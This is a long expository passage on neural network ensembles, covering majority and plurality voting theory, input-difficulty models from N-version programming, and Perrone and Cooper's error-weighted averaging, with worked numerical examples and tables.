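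That improvement depends on the networks making errors independently, which means that on a randomly chosen input, knowing that one network is wrong doesn't change the chance that another is wrong. Hansen and Salamon acknowledged that real networks don't meet this condition, because some inputs are harder than others. The formula also assumes that every network has the same error rate, but this matters less, since networks trained in the same way tend to be similarly accurate.

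### When the wrong answers scatter

With more than two classes, an ensemble can be right even if no majority of its networks chooses the correct class. Suppose five networks classify a handwritten 4. Two of them call it a 4, and the others call it a 9, a 7 and a 1. No class has three votes, so under the majority rule the ensemble is wrong. The plurality rule picks the class with the most votes, which is 4.

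Hansen and Salamon modelled the vote with M possible answers, one of them correct. Each network errs with probability p. Under their "random errors" assumption, a network that errs is equally likely to give any of the M − 1 wrong answers, so each wrong answer has probability p/(M − 1). The plurality's accuracy is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways N votes can fall with the correct answer ahead of every other.

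With five networks, plurality succeeds whenever majority does, and also when exactly two networks are right and the other three give three different wrong answers. With ten possible answers, three random wrong answers all differ with probability 8/9 × 7/9, or 0.69. At p = 0.2, exactly two networks are right with probability 0.0512, so the error rate falls by 0.035, from 0.058 under majority to 0.023 under plurality. The following table counts ties as errors.

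| Possible answers | Five-network error when p = 0.2 | Five-network error when p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 0.058 | 0.683 |
| 4 | 0.047 | 0.606 |
| 10 | 0.023 | 0.444 |

In the last column each network is wrong more often than right, so a majority vote is wrong even more often than a single network. Plurality with ten answers still beats the single network, because the correct answer gets 40% of the votes on average and each wrong one gets less than 7%. As the ensemble grows, plurality approaches perfect accuracy whenever 1 − p is greater than p/(M − 1), or equivalently p < 1 − 1/M. This limit on p is one half for two answers and 0.9 for ten.

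Real errors are seldom spread evenly across the wrong answers. A badly written 4 looks like a 9 far more often than it looks like a 3, so the vote is mostly between two of the ten classes. Hansen and Salamon therefore treated M as an "effective degree of confusion", the number of answers the networks actually confuse, which may be much smaller than the number of classes. One way to estimate M is to measure how often two networks that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. If errors are random, this happens with probability 1/(M − 1), so M = 1 + 1/f, where f is the observed frequency.

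A benchmark of language models illustrates how low M can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If that is the chance that two failing models agree, the effective degree of confusion is about 2.1, and the limit on p is barely above one half. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. That is a harsher comparison than Hansen and Salamon's, because their formulas compare the vote with a typical member of the ensemble. But wrong answers clearly can cluster on one attractive option, and a plurality vote then gets little benefit from errors being spread across different options.

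### Inputs that are hard for every network

Hansen and Salamon replaced the assumption of independence with a model from N-version programming. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) imagined a large population of programmers who could each write a program to the same specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the fraction of their programs that would fail on it, so harder inputs have a higher θ. An N-version system consists of N programs drawn at random from this population. The system fails if a majority of its programs fail, even if their wrong outputs differ. Eckhardt and Lee accepted that a system can at least detect such a disagreement, but they assumed that in critical uses no higher authority could step in.

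For neural networks, the population is all the networks a training procedure could produce from different random starts. The model fits networks better than programmers because researchers do draw the starting weights at random. For a fixed input x, the votes are then independent and each is wrong with probability θ(x), so the binomial formula applies with θ(x) in place of p. The ensemble's overall error rate is the average of that formula over all inputs. It depends only on N and on the difficulty distribution, which describes how common the different values of θ are.

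Independence on each input does not guarantee independence overall. Suppose θ is 0.4 on half the inputs and 0.6 on the other half. Each network is then wrong half the time on average, but two networks are both wrong with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, not the 0.25 that independence would give. In general, the chance that both are wrong is the average of θ², which exceeds the square of the average θ by the variance of θ. Eckhardt and Lee concluded that independence holds only if θ is the same for practically every input, which a low error rate does not show.

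They also showed how much the difference can matter for reliable software. In one of their hypothetical populations of programs, 99% of inputs cause no failures, no input makes more than 10% of the programs fail, and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. An engineer who assumed the programs fail independently would calculate that a vote of five is enough to get the failure rate below one in a billion, but under their model it takes seventeen.

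In a very large ensemble, the majority is almost certainly right on an input with θ below one half and almost certainly wrong on an input with θ above one half. The error rate therefore approaches the share of inputs with θ above one half, plus half the share with θ exactly one half. It gets close to zero only if most of the networks are right on nearly every input.

### When a vote does harm

A large vote can even have a higher error rate than one network. Suppose 80% of a task's inputs are easy, with a failure rate of 0.05, and 20% are hard, with a failure rate of 0.6. One network errs on 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 16% of inputs. An infinitely large majority vote errs on 20%, because it gets every easy input right but every hard one wrong, including the 40% of hard inputs that a single network would get right.

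Small ensembles still help in this example. Three networks reduce the error on easy inputs from 5% to 0.7% and raise it on hard ones from 60% to 64.8%, for an overall error of 13.5%. With more networks, the error on easy inputs has little room to fall, while the error on hard ones keeps rising. The overall error is 13.7% with five networks, and ensembles of seventeen or more do worse than a single network.

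Chen, Davis and colleagues saw this reversal with language models in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (2024). They asked GPT-3.5 each question many times and took the most common answer. On high-school physics questions, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls grew, because more calls helped on the easy questions and hurt on the hard ones. The answers all came from one model rather than from separately trained networks, but the same difficulty model describes both cases.

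Chen and colleagues also worked out the best number of votes for a two-group task with two possible answers. In terms of failure rates, if a share s of inputs is easy with failure rate e, and the rest are hard with failure rate d, the best number is about

2 × ln[s(1 − 2e) / ((1 − s)(2d − 1))] / ln[d(1 − d) / (e(1 − e))]

This applies when adding networks to the vote helps at first and hurts later. For the 80:20 case it is 2 × ln 18 / ln 5.05, or about 3.6, which fits the finding that three networks are best.

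Hansen and Salamon thought that harmful cases would be rare. Voting does harm only when there are many inputs on which networks fail slightly more than half the time, and no comparable group on which they fail slightly less than half the time. If the failure rate on the hard inputs in the example were 0.45, a large vote would get nearly all of them right. If it were 0.9, one network would err on 22% of all inputs and a large vote on 20%. Voting would still help because a single network would get few of the hard inputs right anyway. In this example, a very large vote does harm only if the failure rate on the hard inputs is between 0.5 and 0.8.

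Eckhardt and Lee thought a similar example of their own was "perhaps highly unlikely", and they proved a general condition under which voting can't hurt on average, for any odd number of voters. Inputs with a θ at any given distance below one half must be at least as common as those at the same distance above it. The 80:20 case breaks this condition because it has inputs at 0.6 but none at 0.4. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and three networks do well in the 80:20 case without it. Whether real tasks satisfy it is an empirical matter, and multiple-choice questions with one tempting wrong answer are an obvious place to look for violations.

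### A guess at the difficulty distribution

To predict an ensemble's error, one needs the whole difficulty distribution, and a researcher may know only the average error rate. Hansen and Salamon filled the gap with the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and the principle is to choose the most spread-out distribution that agrees with the known facts, so as not to assume anything further. If the only known fact is the average of θ, which must lie between 0 and 1, the result is an exponential curve:

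density of θ proportional to e^(−λθ)

The curve is highest at θ = 0 and falls steadily, so most inputs are easy and a few are hard. The constant λ sets the average θ, and for an average of 0.16 it is about 6.2. The share of inputs with θ above one half is then 1/(1 + e^(λ/2)), or 4.4%, which is the error rate of an infinitely large vote.

The table sets this guess beside the other two models. In all three, one network errs on 16% of inputs.

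| Networks | Independent errors | Maximum entropy | 80:20 case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.105 | 0.135 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.084 | 0.137 |
| 9 | 0.007 | 0.068 | 0.147 |
| 17 | 0.0005 | 0.057 | 0.160 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0.044 | 0.200 |

The maximum-entropy column allows for shared difficulty, and its gains shrink quickly after the first few networks. But it can't serve as evidence that voting helps, because the assumed distribution rules out the harmful cases before anyone has looked at the networks. Whenever the average error is below one half, the curve slopes downward, so at every distance from one half, more inputs have error rates below it than above it. This is Eckhardt and Lee's condition, and Liu shows that the error then falls with every added pair of voters.

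The networks' average error rate alone can't rule out the possibility that they all fail on the same inputs. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, gives the example of a task on which each input is either always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly. If all networks fail on the same 16% of inputs, any vote among them also fails on 16%.

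A second measurement, of how often two networks are wrong together, narrows the possibilities considerably. Liu proves that a vote of three always beats one network, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like, if exactly one of two voters is wrong more than twice as often as both are. In the 80:20 case these figures are 17.2% and 7.4%, so the condition is narrowly met, and three networks do help. Meeting it does not guarantee that seventeen will. Liu also fitted a maximum-entropy curve to both measurements, using language models' repeated answers to yes-or-no questions, and found that the curve overestimated the vote's accuracy on average.

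### Adding two weaker networks

So far every network has come from the same population. Hansen and Salamon also asked whether a good network can gain from voting with worse ones. Their example has three networks with independent errors and error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The vote fails if at least two of them are wrong:

| Which networks are wrong | Probability |
|---|---|
| The best and one weaker network | 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 |
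| Both weaker networks only | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036 |
| All three | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004 |
| Total | 0.072 |

The best network errs on 10% of inputs and the two added networks each err on 20%, but a vote of all three errs on 7.2%.

How bad can the weaker networks be? They help when the best network is wrong and both of them are right. They hurt when the best network is right and both of them are wrong. On all other inputs the vote does as well or as badly as the best network. Let a be the best network's error rate and q the error rate of each of the others. The vote has the lower error rate when

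a(1 − q)² > (1 − a)q²

Taking square roots and rearranging gives q/(1 − q) < √(a/(1 − a)). For a = 0.1 the right-hand side is one third, so q must be below 0.25. The relative margin is wider when a is small. With a = 0.01, the other two networks can have error rates of up to 0.09, nine times as high, because two independent networks with that error rate are both wrong on fewer than 1% of inputs.

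This result doesn't need the random errors assumption, since with three voters a correct answer can win only by a majority. It does need the networks' errors to be independent, which Hansen and Salamon themselves said they are not. If the two weaker networks made exactly the same mistakes, they would decide every vote, and the ensemble would err on 20% of inputs. If the best network's errors remain independent of the others', a much smaller overlap is enough to cancel the gain. The vote loses its advantage once the two weaker networks are both wrong on 7.5% of inputs instead of 4%, an error correlation between them of only 0.22.

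## What did Hansen and Salamon's experiments show?

In *Neural Network Ensembles*, Hansen and Salamon (1990) proposed using cross-validation to choose a network's size and settings, then training several such networks and having them vote to remove some of the remaining generalization error. They tested voting on two invented tasks, a small one that is easy to show in a figure and a larger one that supplied most of their evidence. Voting reduced the error, but on the noisiest inputs of the larger task, the networks made too many of the same mistakes for voting to remove them all.

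### Three networks that each get a quarter wrong

The small task was a continuous version of "exclusive or" (XOR), the problem that no single Adaline can solve. The inputs are two numbers that mark a point in a square, and diagonally opposite quarters of the square belong to the same class. Hansen and Salamon trained networks with six hidden neurons on this task and displayed three of them, with error rates between 25% and 30%. The majority vote of the three came much closer to the correct classification of the square than any one of them did.

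A network that learns three of the quarters and misses the fourth has an error rate of 25%. If three networks each miss a different quarter, at least two are right at every point, so the vote is always right. If they all miss the same quarter, the vote is wrong there too, and the error rate stays at 25%. If their errors are independent, the vote errs on 16% of points when each network errs on 25%, and on 22% when each errs on 30%.

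Hansen and Salamon called this performance unusual, and about half of their single networks solved the task without help. That matters a good deal for how to read the example. Someone who trains three networks has a 7 in 8 chance that at least one is a complete success, and a modest set of held-back points would show which. To compare this with voting, suppose that half of all networks succeed and that the rest each miss one quarter, chosen at random:

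| Method | Chance of a perfect result | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 50% | 12.5% |
| Vote of three | 83% | 4.3% |
| Best of three | 88% | 3.1% |

On these assumptions, voting is much better than trusting a single run, but slightly worse than the old practice of keeping the best network. The example of three networks shows that failed networks can make up for each other's errors, but not that a researcher facing this task should have used voting.

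### Ten patterns with flipped bits

For the main task, Hansen and Salamon picked ten random 20-bit patterns and trained networks to identify which pattern a damaged copy came from. They made 100 training examples by flipping each bit with a probability of 10%. In the tests, this probability ranged from 0 to 20%, so the noisiest inputs had, on average, twice as many flipped bits as the training examples.

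Because the task is artificial, anyone can calculate how well a perfect classifier would do. An input is more likely to have come from a pattern that differs from it in fewer bits, so the best guess is the closest pattern. At 20% noise, a damaged copy differs on average from its own pattern in 4 bits and from an unrelated random pattern in 10. The second number varies enough that one of the nine unrelated patterns will sometimes be closer than the true one. The following figures are new calculations, averaged over all possible draws of ten patterns, with ties settled at random.

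| Chance that each bit flips | Average number of flipped bits | Error of a perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 2 | 1.2% |
| 15% | 3 | 4.7% |
| 20% | 4 | 12.1% |

So at low noise nearly every mistake comes from the network rather than the noise, and a vote could in principle remove it. At 20% noise, about one input in eight has been changed so much that it looks more like some other pattern. A well-trained network ought to assign it to that other pattern, which counts as an error. The ten patterns that Hansen and Salamon drew may have been somewhat easier or harder than average, since a single pair of similar patterns makes a difference. In a typical draw, the closest two patterns differ in only about 5 of their 20 bits.

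### Choosing the size of the hidden layer

Before combining the networks, Hansen and Salamon used cross-validation to decide how many hidden neurons they should have. The error on the training examples can't guide this choice, because a larger network can nearly always fit them better. With one output for each pattern, a network with ten hidden neurons has 300 connections between neurons, or three for every training example, which is enough to learn some of the accidental flips as if they were part of the patterns. A network with too few hidden neurons can't distinguish all ten patterns.

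This step makes the later comparison fairer, since the ensemble has to improve on a network of a sensible size. But cross-validation on this scale is imprecise. If a network's true error rate is 10%, its measured error on 100 held-back examples has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so a small difference between two sizes could easily be due to chance. Random starting weights add more variation, unless the researcher averages several runs at each size.

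A subtler problem is that cross-validating single networks finds the size that works best alone, which may not be the size that works best in a vote. Suppose that networks of one size err on 10% of inputs, always the same ones, while larger networks err on 12% but independently of each other. Cross-validation would favour the smaller networks, but a vote of three of them would still err on 10% of inputs, while a vote of three larger ones would err on only 4%. Real networks are never this extreme, but the example shows how choosing the best size for single networks can make the vote less accurate than it could be.

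### How many networks, and which vote?

Hansen and Salamon compared single networks with ensembles of 3, 5, 11 and 15. Later researchers concluded from this work that about ten networks are enough in practice. The theory gives that number some support. Under the maximum-entropy guess, if a single network errs on 16% of inputs, a majority vote of nine achieves about four fifths of the improvement that an infinite ensemble would.

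Opitz and Maclin (2011) checked the advice in *Popular Ensemble Methods*, first published in 1999, by testing neural networks and decision trees on 23 data sets from real problems. They used tenfold cross-validation, which holds back each tenth of the data in turn, and repeated the procedure five times. In the section *Ensemble Size* (Opitz and Maclin, 1999), they averaged the error rates over all the data sets for ensembles of up to 100 members. For neural networks, most of the reduction in error came with the first ten to fifteen members. The number held up well, although this was not an exact repeat of the 1990 experiment because these networks had trained on altered versions of the training set. Some ensembles of decision trees kept improving until about 25 members.

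Plurality voting is correct whenever majority voting is, so the only question is how much more often it is correct. The XOR task has two classes and an odd number of voters, so the two rules give identical results. In the ten-pattern task, plurality should gain most at high noise, where fewer networks recognize the pattern and the correct answer is more likely to get the most votes without a majority.

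An ensemble has more neurons than any of its members, which might explain its lower error. Hansen and Salamon therefore also compared ensembles with two-layer networks that had as many hidden neurons as the whole ensemble. This is a better control than comparing an ensemble with one of its members, but the neurons still learn differently. Backpropagation adjusts all the weights of a large network together to reduce one shared error, so a poor local minimum affects the whole network. The members of an ensemble are trained separately, so one poor run affects only one vote. If the ensemble has lower error in such a comparison, separate training is a likely reason, but so is the smaller size of each member, which limits how many accidental flips it can learn.

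### How well the predictions held

If the networks' errors had been independent and each network was usually right, the majority's error would have approached zero as the ensemble grew. At 20% noise, Hansen and Salamon put the limit at about 0.2, which means that most of the networks were wrong on about a fifth of the inputs. Eckhardt and Lee's model allows for a limit above zero.

The calculation for a perfect classifier helps explain the figure of 0.2, since roughly 0.12 of it is unavoidable on a typical draw of patterns. The other 0.08 or so can come from two kinds of input. On some, most networks probably chose the same wrong pattern although the right one was closer, and voting cannot correct that. On others, the correct pattern probably had the most votes but not more than half, so the majority rule produced an error that plurality would avoid.

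How many it recovers depends on the effective degree of confusion, M, which is the number of answers the networks actually confuse. Hansen and Salamon fitted values of about 4, 5, 7 and 9. The table shows the quantities that matter for a vote, calculated from these values under the random-errors assumption.

| Degree of confusion | Chance that two wrong networks agree | Large plurality succeeds if fewer than this share are wrong |
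|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 80% |
| 7 | 17% | 86% |
| 9 | 12.5% | 89% |

For a majority vote, the limit in the last column would be 50%, so plurality has a real advantage even at the lowest fitted value. The highest fitted value is close to 10, the value expected if wrong answers were spread evenly over the nine other patterns. This is natural for random patterns, which don't resemble each other the way a 4 resembles a 9.

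The fit is weaker evidence than a prediction would be, because Hansen and Salamon chose M to match results they already had. A single value of M also can't describe every input. If it did, a very large plurality would be almost perfect whenever every input stayed below the limit in the table. That is impossible at 20% noise, where even the best possible classifier errs on about 12% of inputs. Those inputs lead the networks to the same wrong pattern, so their errors don't scatter at all. The fitted values are therefore useful for summarizing votes among a few networks but not for predicting how well a hundred would do.

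The same kind of calculation shows that the ten-pattern task could have been solved without a neural network. If the 100 training examples are split evenly, there are ten damaged copies of each pattern. Taking the more common value of each bit among the ten copies recovers all 200 bits of the ten patterns about five times in six, and otherwise usually gets one bit wrong. Assigning each new example to the closest recovered pattern would then give an error rate very near the 12% minimum at 20% noise. This doesn't count against the experiment as a test of voting, but it does mean that the ensemble was partly making up for a weakness of the networks, which had to learn from examples a rule that a statistician could have written down.

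### One training set or seven

Hansen and Salamon trained some ensembles on a shared training set, so that the networks differed only in their training runs, and others on independent sets, with fresh examples for each network. The theory suggests this should matter because some mistakes come from the random start and others from the training examples, which may by chance make two patterns look more alike than they are. Networks trained on the same examples all share the second kind of mistake.

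A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that one training set in five is misleading about a certain input. Networks trained on a misleading set get the input wrong 90% of the time, and all other networks get it wrong 5% of the time. A single network is therefore wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22%. If seven networks share one training set, their majority vote is wrong 20% of the time, because it is almost always wrong when that set is misleading and almost never wrong otherwise. If each of the seven has its own set, the vote is wrong less than 5% of the time.

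But seven independent sets of 100 examples contain 700 examples, seven times as many as a single network had, so any gain over that network combines the effects of voting and of more data. A comparison with one network trained on all 700 is missing. A researcher with 700 examples may well do best to train every network on all of them and then take a vote, rather than divide them among the networks.

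The evidence on shared training sets is thus the more useful part, since sharing a set takes computing time but no new data, and later work on real problems was encouraging. Opitz and Maclin tested a plain ensemble whose networks all used the full training set and differed only in their random initial weights, and found it "surprisingly effective". It often did as well as bagging, a 1990s method that gives each network its own training set, drawn at random from the original with repeats allowed. Bagging imitates independent sets without new data, but each network sees fewer different examples, about 63 out of an original 100. Random initial weights alone apparently produced about as much useful disagreement as bagging on many of the 23 data sets.

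### Handwritten digits

The two 1990 tasks were artificial in ways that could favour voting. For instance, each bit flipped independently of the others. In handwriting, by contrast, someone who closes the top of a 4 changes many pixels at once, and always makes the digit look more like a 9. Hansen, Liisberg and Salamon tested ensembles on this harder kind of variation in *Ensemble methods for handwritten digit recognition* (1992).

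They also used a different kind of network, built from look-up tables. Each table reads a few randomly chosen pixels of the image, called its receptive field. *Theoretical Analysis and Improved Decision Criteria for the n-Tuple Classifier* (Jørgensen and Linneberg, 1999) explains the standard version. A table has a row for each class and a column for each combination of values that its pixels can take. For example, a table that reads 8 black-or-white pixels to classify digits has 10 rows and 256 columns. All cells start at 0. Each training image sets one cell to 1 in every table, in the row of its class and the column that matches its pixels. To classify a new image, each table finds the column that matches the image's pixels and votes for every class with a 1 there. The class with the most votes wins.

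The number of pixels per table controls how far the network generalizes. If a new image matches a training image on 90% of all pixels, the probability that a table's 8 random pixels have the same values in both is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If the images match on only 70%, the probability is 6%. With 20 pixels per table, these probabilities fall to 12% and less than 0.1%, so the network recognizes little beyond its training images. With very few pixels per table, images of different digits fill the same columns and the votes become ambiguous.

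Such a network learns in one pass through the examples. It doesn't use gradual descent, so it has no local minima, and two networks differ only because their tables read different pixels. The digit study therefore tests whether voting works on real data, but not whether local minima are what makes networks disagree usefully. As Liisberg had pointed out, one can also cross-validate the tables with almost no extra computation. To test the network on a training image as if that image had been left out of training, one ignores the cells that only this image had set to 1, without retraining.

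Hansen and colleagues found that the consensus of a group of networks outperformed the best individual network in the group. This is a stronger result than beating the average member, and the XOR example could not establish it for networks in general. Ensembles of moderate size improved performance by 20 to 25%. After training on a medium-sized database, the ensemble correctly classified 94% of digits written by a separate group of people, with no option to reject doubtful ones. This test was fairly demanding because the networks had not been trained on those people's handwriting.

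The improvement of 20 to 25% probably refers to the error rate. If so, an ensemble error of 6% corresponds to about 7.5 or 8% for a single network. Three networks with independent errors at that rate would have cut the error by more than three quarters, and the maximum-entropy guess implies a cut of about 60%. Both predictions start from a typical network, so the predicted cuts would be somewhat smaller if Hansen and colleagues measured the improvement from the best one, but still much larger than the reported improvement. Badly written digits seem to have been hard for most of the networks at once, far more than the maximum-entropy curve allows.

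A look-up-table network is already a vote among its tables. An ensemble of ten such networks has ten times as many tables as one network, and a single network with all of those tables might have done about as well as the ensemble, even though the ensemble beat its best member. In the study's preliminary experiments on a large database, the ensemble approach could match the state of the art, but only with receptive fields that Hansen and colleagues had optimized, so that result was partly due to better-chosen pixels.

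## How were networks weighted by their errors, and how does this relate to forecasting?

Hansen and Salamon gave every network one vote, regardless of how accurate it was or how close its decision was. Michael Perrone and Leon Cooper of Brown University instead combined the networks' numerical outputs, so they could use averages, squared errors and weights, as forecasters did. *When Networks Disagree* (Perrone and Cooper, 1992) described one method that averages the outputs and another that weights them by measured errors. These weights are the forecasters' minimum-variance weights, though Perrone and Cooper cited no forecasting research.

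### Averaging the outputs

Perrone and Cooper objected to the usual practice of keeping only the network with the lowest error on held-out data. Those data are a random sample, so that network may have had the lowest error by chance, and another may do better on new inputs.

Perrone and Cooper's Basic Ensemble Method takes the simple average of the networks' outputs. Averaging the connection weights instead would not work, because even networks that compute the same function can have their hidden neurons in different orders.

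The error of the averaged output is the sum of the N networks' errors divided by N. Squaring it gives N squared errors and N(N − 1) products of two different networks' errors, all divided by N². If the errors average zero and are uncorrelated, the products average zero too, which leaves

(E₁ + E₂ + … + E_N) / N² = (average of the E's) / N

where E₁ is the first network's mean squared error, and so on. Ten such networks would together have a tenth of the mean squared error of a typical member. Perrone and Cooper wrote that a larger population could "in principle make the estimation error arbitrarily small", but added that the assumptions break down as N grows.

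The factor of N is relative to the average error of the individual networks, not to the error of the best one. If two networks with uncorrelated errors have mean squared errors of 1 and 9, averaging their outputs gives a mean squared error of 2.5, which is half the mean of 5 but much worse than the better network's 1. With two such networks, averaging beats the better one only if the worse network's mean squared error is less than three times as large.

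Perrone and Cooper also gave an example in which averaging does harm. A statistician wants to estimate a bell curve of known width from a sample. She can centre a curve on the sample mean, or she can leave out each observation in turn, centre a curve on the mean of the rest, and average the curves. The averaged curve is the worse estimate. The separate curves come from nearly the same data, so their errors are strongly correlated, and averaging curves with slightly different centres makes the result a little too wide.

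The derivation applies to squared error, but people judge a classifier by how often it picks the wrong class. Kagan Tumer and Joydeep Ghosh later connected the two in *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification* by treating a network's outputs as estimates of the probability of each class. Errors in these estimates shift the boundary between two classes away from its best position, and the extra misclassifications grow with the square of the shift. Averaging N networks with unbiased, uncorrelated errors therefore divides the extra error rate by N, but it doesn't reduce the error that even the best possible classifier would make. If that unavoidable error is 5% and each network errs on 8% of inputs, an average of three networks errs on about 6%.

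### The matrix of error products

Perrone and Cooper's "Generalized Ensemble Method" drops the assumptions of zero average and zero correlation. The researcher runs every network on held-out data and calculates a square table, C. The entry in row i and column j is the average product of the errors of networks i and j, so the diagonal contains the mean squared errors. The weights add up to one and minimize the mean squared error of the combination. Network i gets

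(sum of row i of C⁻¹) / (sum of all entries of C⁻¹)

Newbold and Granger had published the same formula in 1974 for any number of forecasts, with the covariance matrix Σ in place of C. The two matrices are equal if the predictors are unbiased. Otherwise, C includes the bias, so the weights minimize mean squared error instead of error variance. This difference mostly disappears in practice, because Bates and Granger's covariance rules also used raw products of past errors. For two networks, Perrone and Cooper's weights are exactly those of the window rule with covariance, calculated from held-out examples instead of recent months. If the error products between different networks are all zero, each weight is proportional to one over the network's mean squared error, which is Laplace's rule.

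Suppose three networks, A, B and C, have these average error products:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The rows of the inverse matrix add up to 7/31, 1/31 and 5/31, for a total of 13/31. Dividing each sum by the total gives weights of 7/13 for A, 1/13 for B and 5/13 for C. Network C is the least accurate, but it gets five times the weight of B, because B is slightly worse than A and makes many of the same mistakes.

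| Method | Weights on A, B and C | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 1, 0, 0 | 4.00 |
| Simple average | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.56 |
| Weights from each network's own error | 0.41, 0.32, 0.27 | 2.59 |
| Average of A and C only | 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Generalized method | 0.54, 0.08, 0.38 | 2.38 |

With uncorrelated errors, the simple average would have reached 5/3, or 1.67. Weighting the networks by their accuracy does slightly worse here than weighting them equally, because it moves weight from C to the overlapping pair.

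Dropping B improves the simple average. Perrone and Cooper gave a test for such cases. Adding a network to an average of N networks helps only if 2N + 1 times the average's mean squared error exceeds the new network's mean squared error plus twice the sum of its error products with the current members. If B is added to A and C, the two sides are 5 × 2.5 = 12.5 and 5 + 2 × (3 + 1) = 13, so B should be left out. But Perrone and Cooper suggested adding networks in order of accuracy to avoid testing every subset, since 20 networks have more than a million subsets. Here that order is A, B, C. Each addition passes the test, so the procedure never tries A and C alone.

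Perrone and Cooper proved that the generalized method can't have a higher mean squared error than the best network or the simple average. Their proof, like the forecasters', requires the true matrix C. They acknowledged that noise in an estimate of C can lead to bad weights.

### Handwritten characters

They tested their approach on handwritten characters from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology database. People had separated and labelled the characters, and preprocessing turned each image into 120 numbers.

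| Characters | Classes | Training examples | Held-out examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 13,241 | 13,241 | 4,767 |
| Capital letters | 26 | 11,912 | 11,912 | 7,078 |
| Small letters | 26 | 12,971 | 12,970 | 6,835 |

For each type of character and several sizes of hidden layer, Perrone and Cooper trained ten networks, starting from different random weights. They used the held-out examples to decide when to stop training and to calculate each network's weight in the ensemble. They then used the test examples to compare the ensemble with the average individual network and with the network that had done best on the held-out examples.

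In plots of the percentage of characters classified correctly, the ensemble beat the average network at every size and did at least as well as the selected best one. They also used a stricter score, which allows a network to reject a character:

score = % correct − % rejected − 10 × (% wrong)

The score is the percentage of characters a network gets right, minus the percentage it rejects, minus ten times the percentage it gets wrong. A network that gets 95% right and 5% wrong scores 45, while one that gets 90% right, rejects 8% and gets 2% wrong scores 62. Rejecting a character improves the expected score if the chance of getting it wrong is more than about 18%. The ensemble scored higher than the selected best network in every plot.

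These results are good evidence for combining networks, but they don't test the full generalized method. "For simplicity", Perrone and Cooper calculated the weights as if the errors were uncorrelated, so they used only the diagonal of C. Economists had recommended the same shortcut because their records were short. By Elliott's approximation, estimating weights for ten forecasters from 40 quarters of data raises the error variance by nearly 25%. For ten networks and about 12,000 held-out examples, the increase is less than 0.1%. Perrone and Cooper therefore had enough data to estimate the full matrix, but unfortunately they didn't report results for it. They also didn't report the simple average separately, so the plots don't show whether the diagonal weights improved on it.

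In another experiment, they added small networks to an ensemble one at a time, each with ten hidden neurons and trained to classify capital letters. The second network improved the score strikingly, and the score levelled off after six or eight. They inferred that a population contains few networks with really different errors, however many local minima there are. The evidence for this general claim was thin, because it came from one random ordering of 20 networks on one task.

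An ensemble of four of these networks scored about the same as an average single network with 40 hidden neurons. Perrone and Cooper saw this as an argument for ensembles, because training a population of large networks to find the best one takes much more computation. But if neighbouring layers are fully connected, the four small networks together have 5,840 connections, the same number as the large one. At that size, splitting the neurons into separate networks gave no clear advantage over training them in one network.

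The design also used only half of the non-test data for training. Perrone and Cooper's remedy was to give each network a different split into training and held-out examples. Every example then helps to train some of the networks, and training can still stop before a network overfits, that is, learns accidental details of its training examples.

### Nearly duplicate networks

As with forecasts, the estimated weights can be very unreliable when two networks are nearly identical. Perrone and Cooper advised removing near-duplicates, which they could find by comparing the rows of C. In their experience, the gain in stability was worth more than the lost information.

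Adding a fourth network, D, to the example shows how this happens. Its errors are A's errors plus a little independent noise with a mean square of 0.1. D contributes nothing that A doesn't, so its best weight is zero. But with 100 held-out examples, the estimated weight on D has a standard deviation of about 0.5, and A's weight moves the other way. D might easily get −0.5 and A slightly more than 1. With 13,000 examples, the standard deviation would be only 0.04.

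Such weights can look absurd but add little error as long as A and D give nearly the same output. With a mean squared difference of 0.1 between the two outputs, an error of 0.5 in the weight on D raises the combined mean squared error by 0.5² × 0.1 = 0.025, or about 1% of its value. But networks trained on the same examples may agree on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones. If the mean squared difference grew to 2, the same error in the weight would raise the combined error by about a fifth.

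Sherif Hashem and Bruce Schmeiser developed much the same theory at Purdue University at about the same time. In his 1993 dissertation, *Optimal linear combinations of neural networks*, Hashem considered four versions of the best linear combination, with or without a constant and with or without the requirement that the weights add up to one. Economists had been comparing the same options, including Granger and Ramanathan's free regression and Holden and Peel's compromise.

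Hashem's main practical concern was collinearity, where some networks' outputs or errors are close to a linear combination of the others'. He found that it sometimes makes the estimated combination less accurate on new data. He therefore developed six algorithms for choosing which networks to drop, and reported that using them with the weighting significantly improved accuracy. His examples included a real-world problem and an empirical study.

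Good networks have highly correlated outputs because they all approximate the same function, but this correlation alone doesn't make the weights hard to estimate. Suppose the target has a variance of 100, and two networks have independent errors with a variance of 4 each. Their outputs have a correlation of 0.96, but the best weights are one half each and are easy to estimate. The weights become hard to estimate when the difference between the networks' outputs is small compared with the error that remains after combining them, as with A and D.

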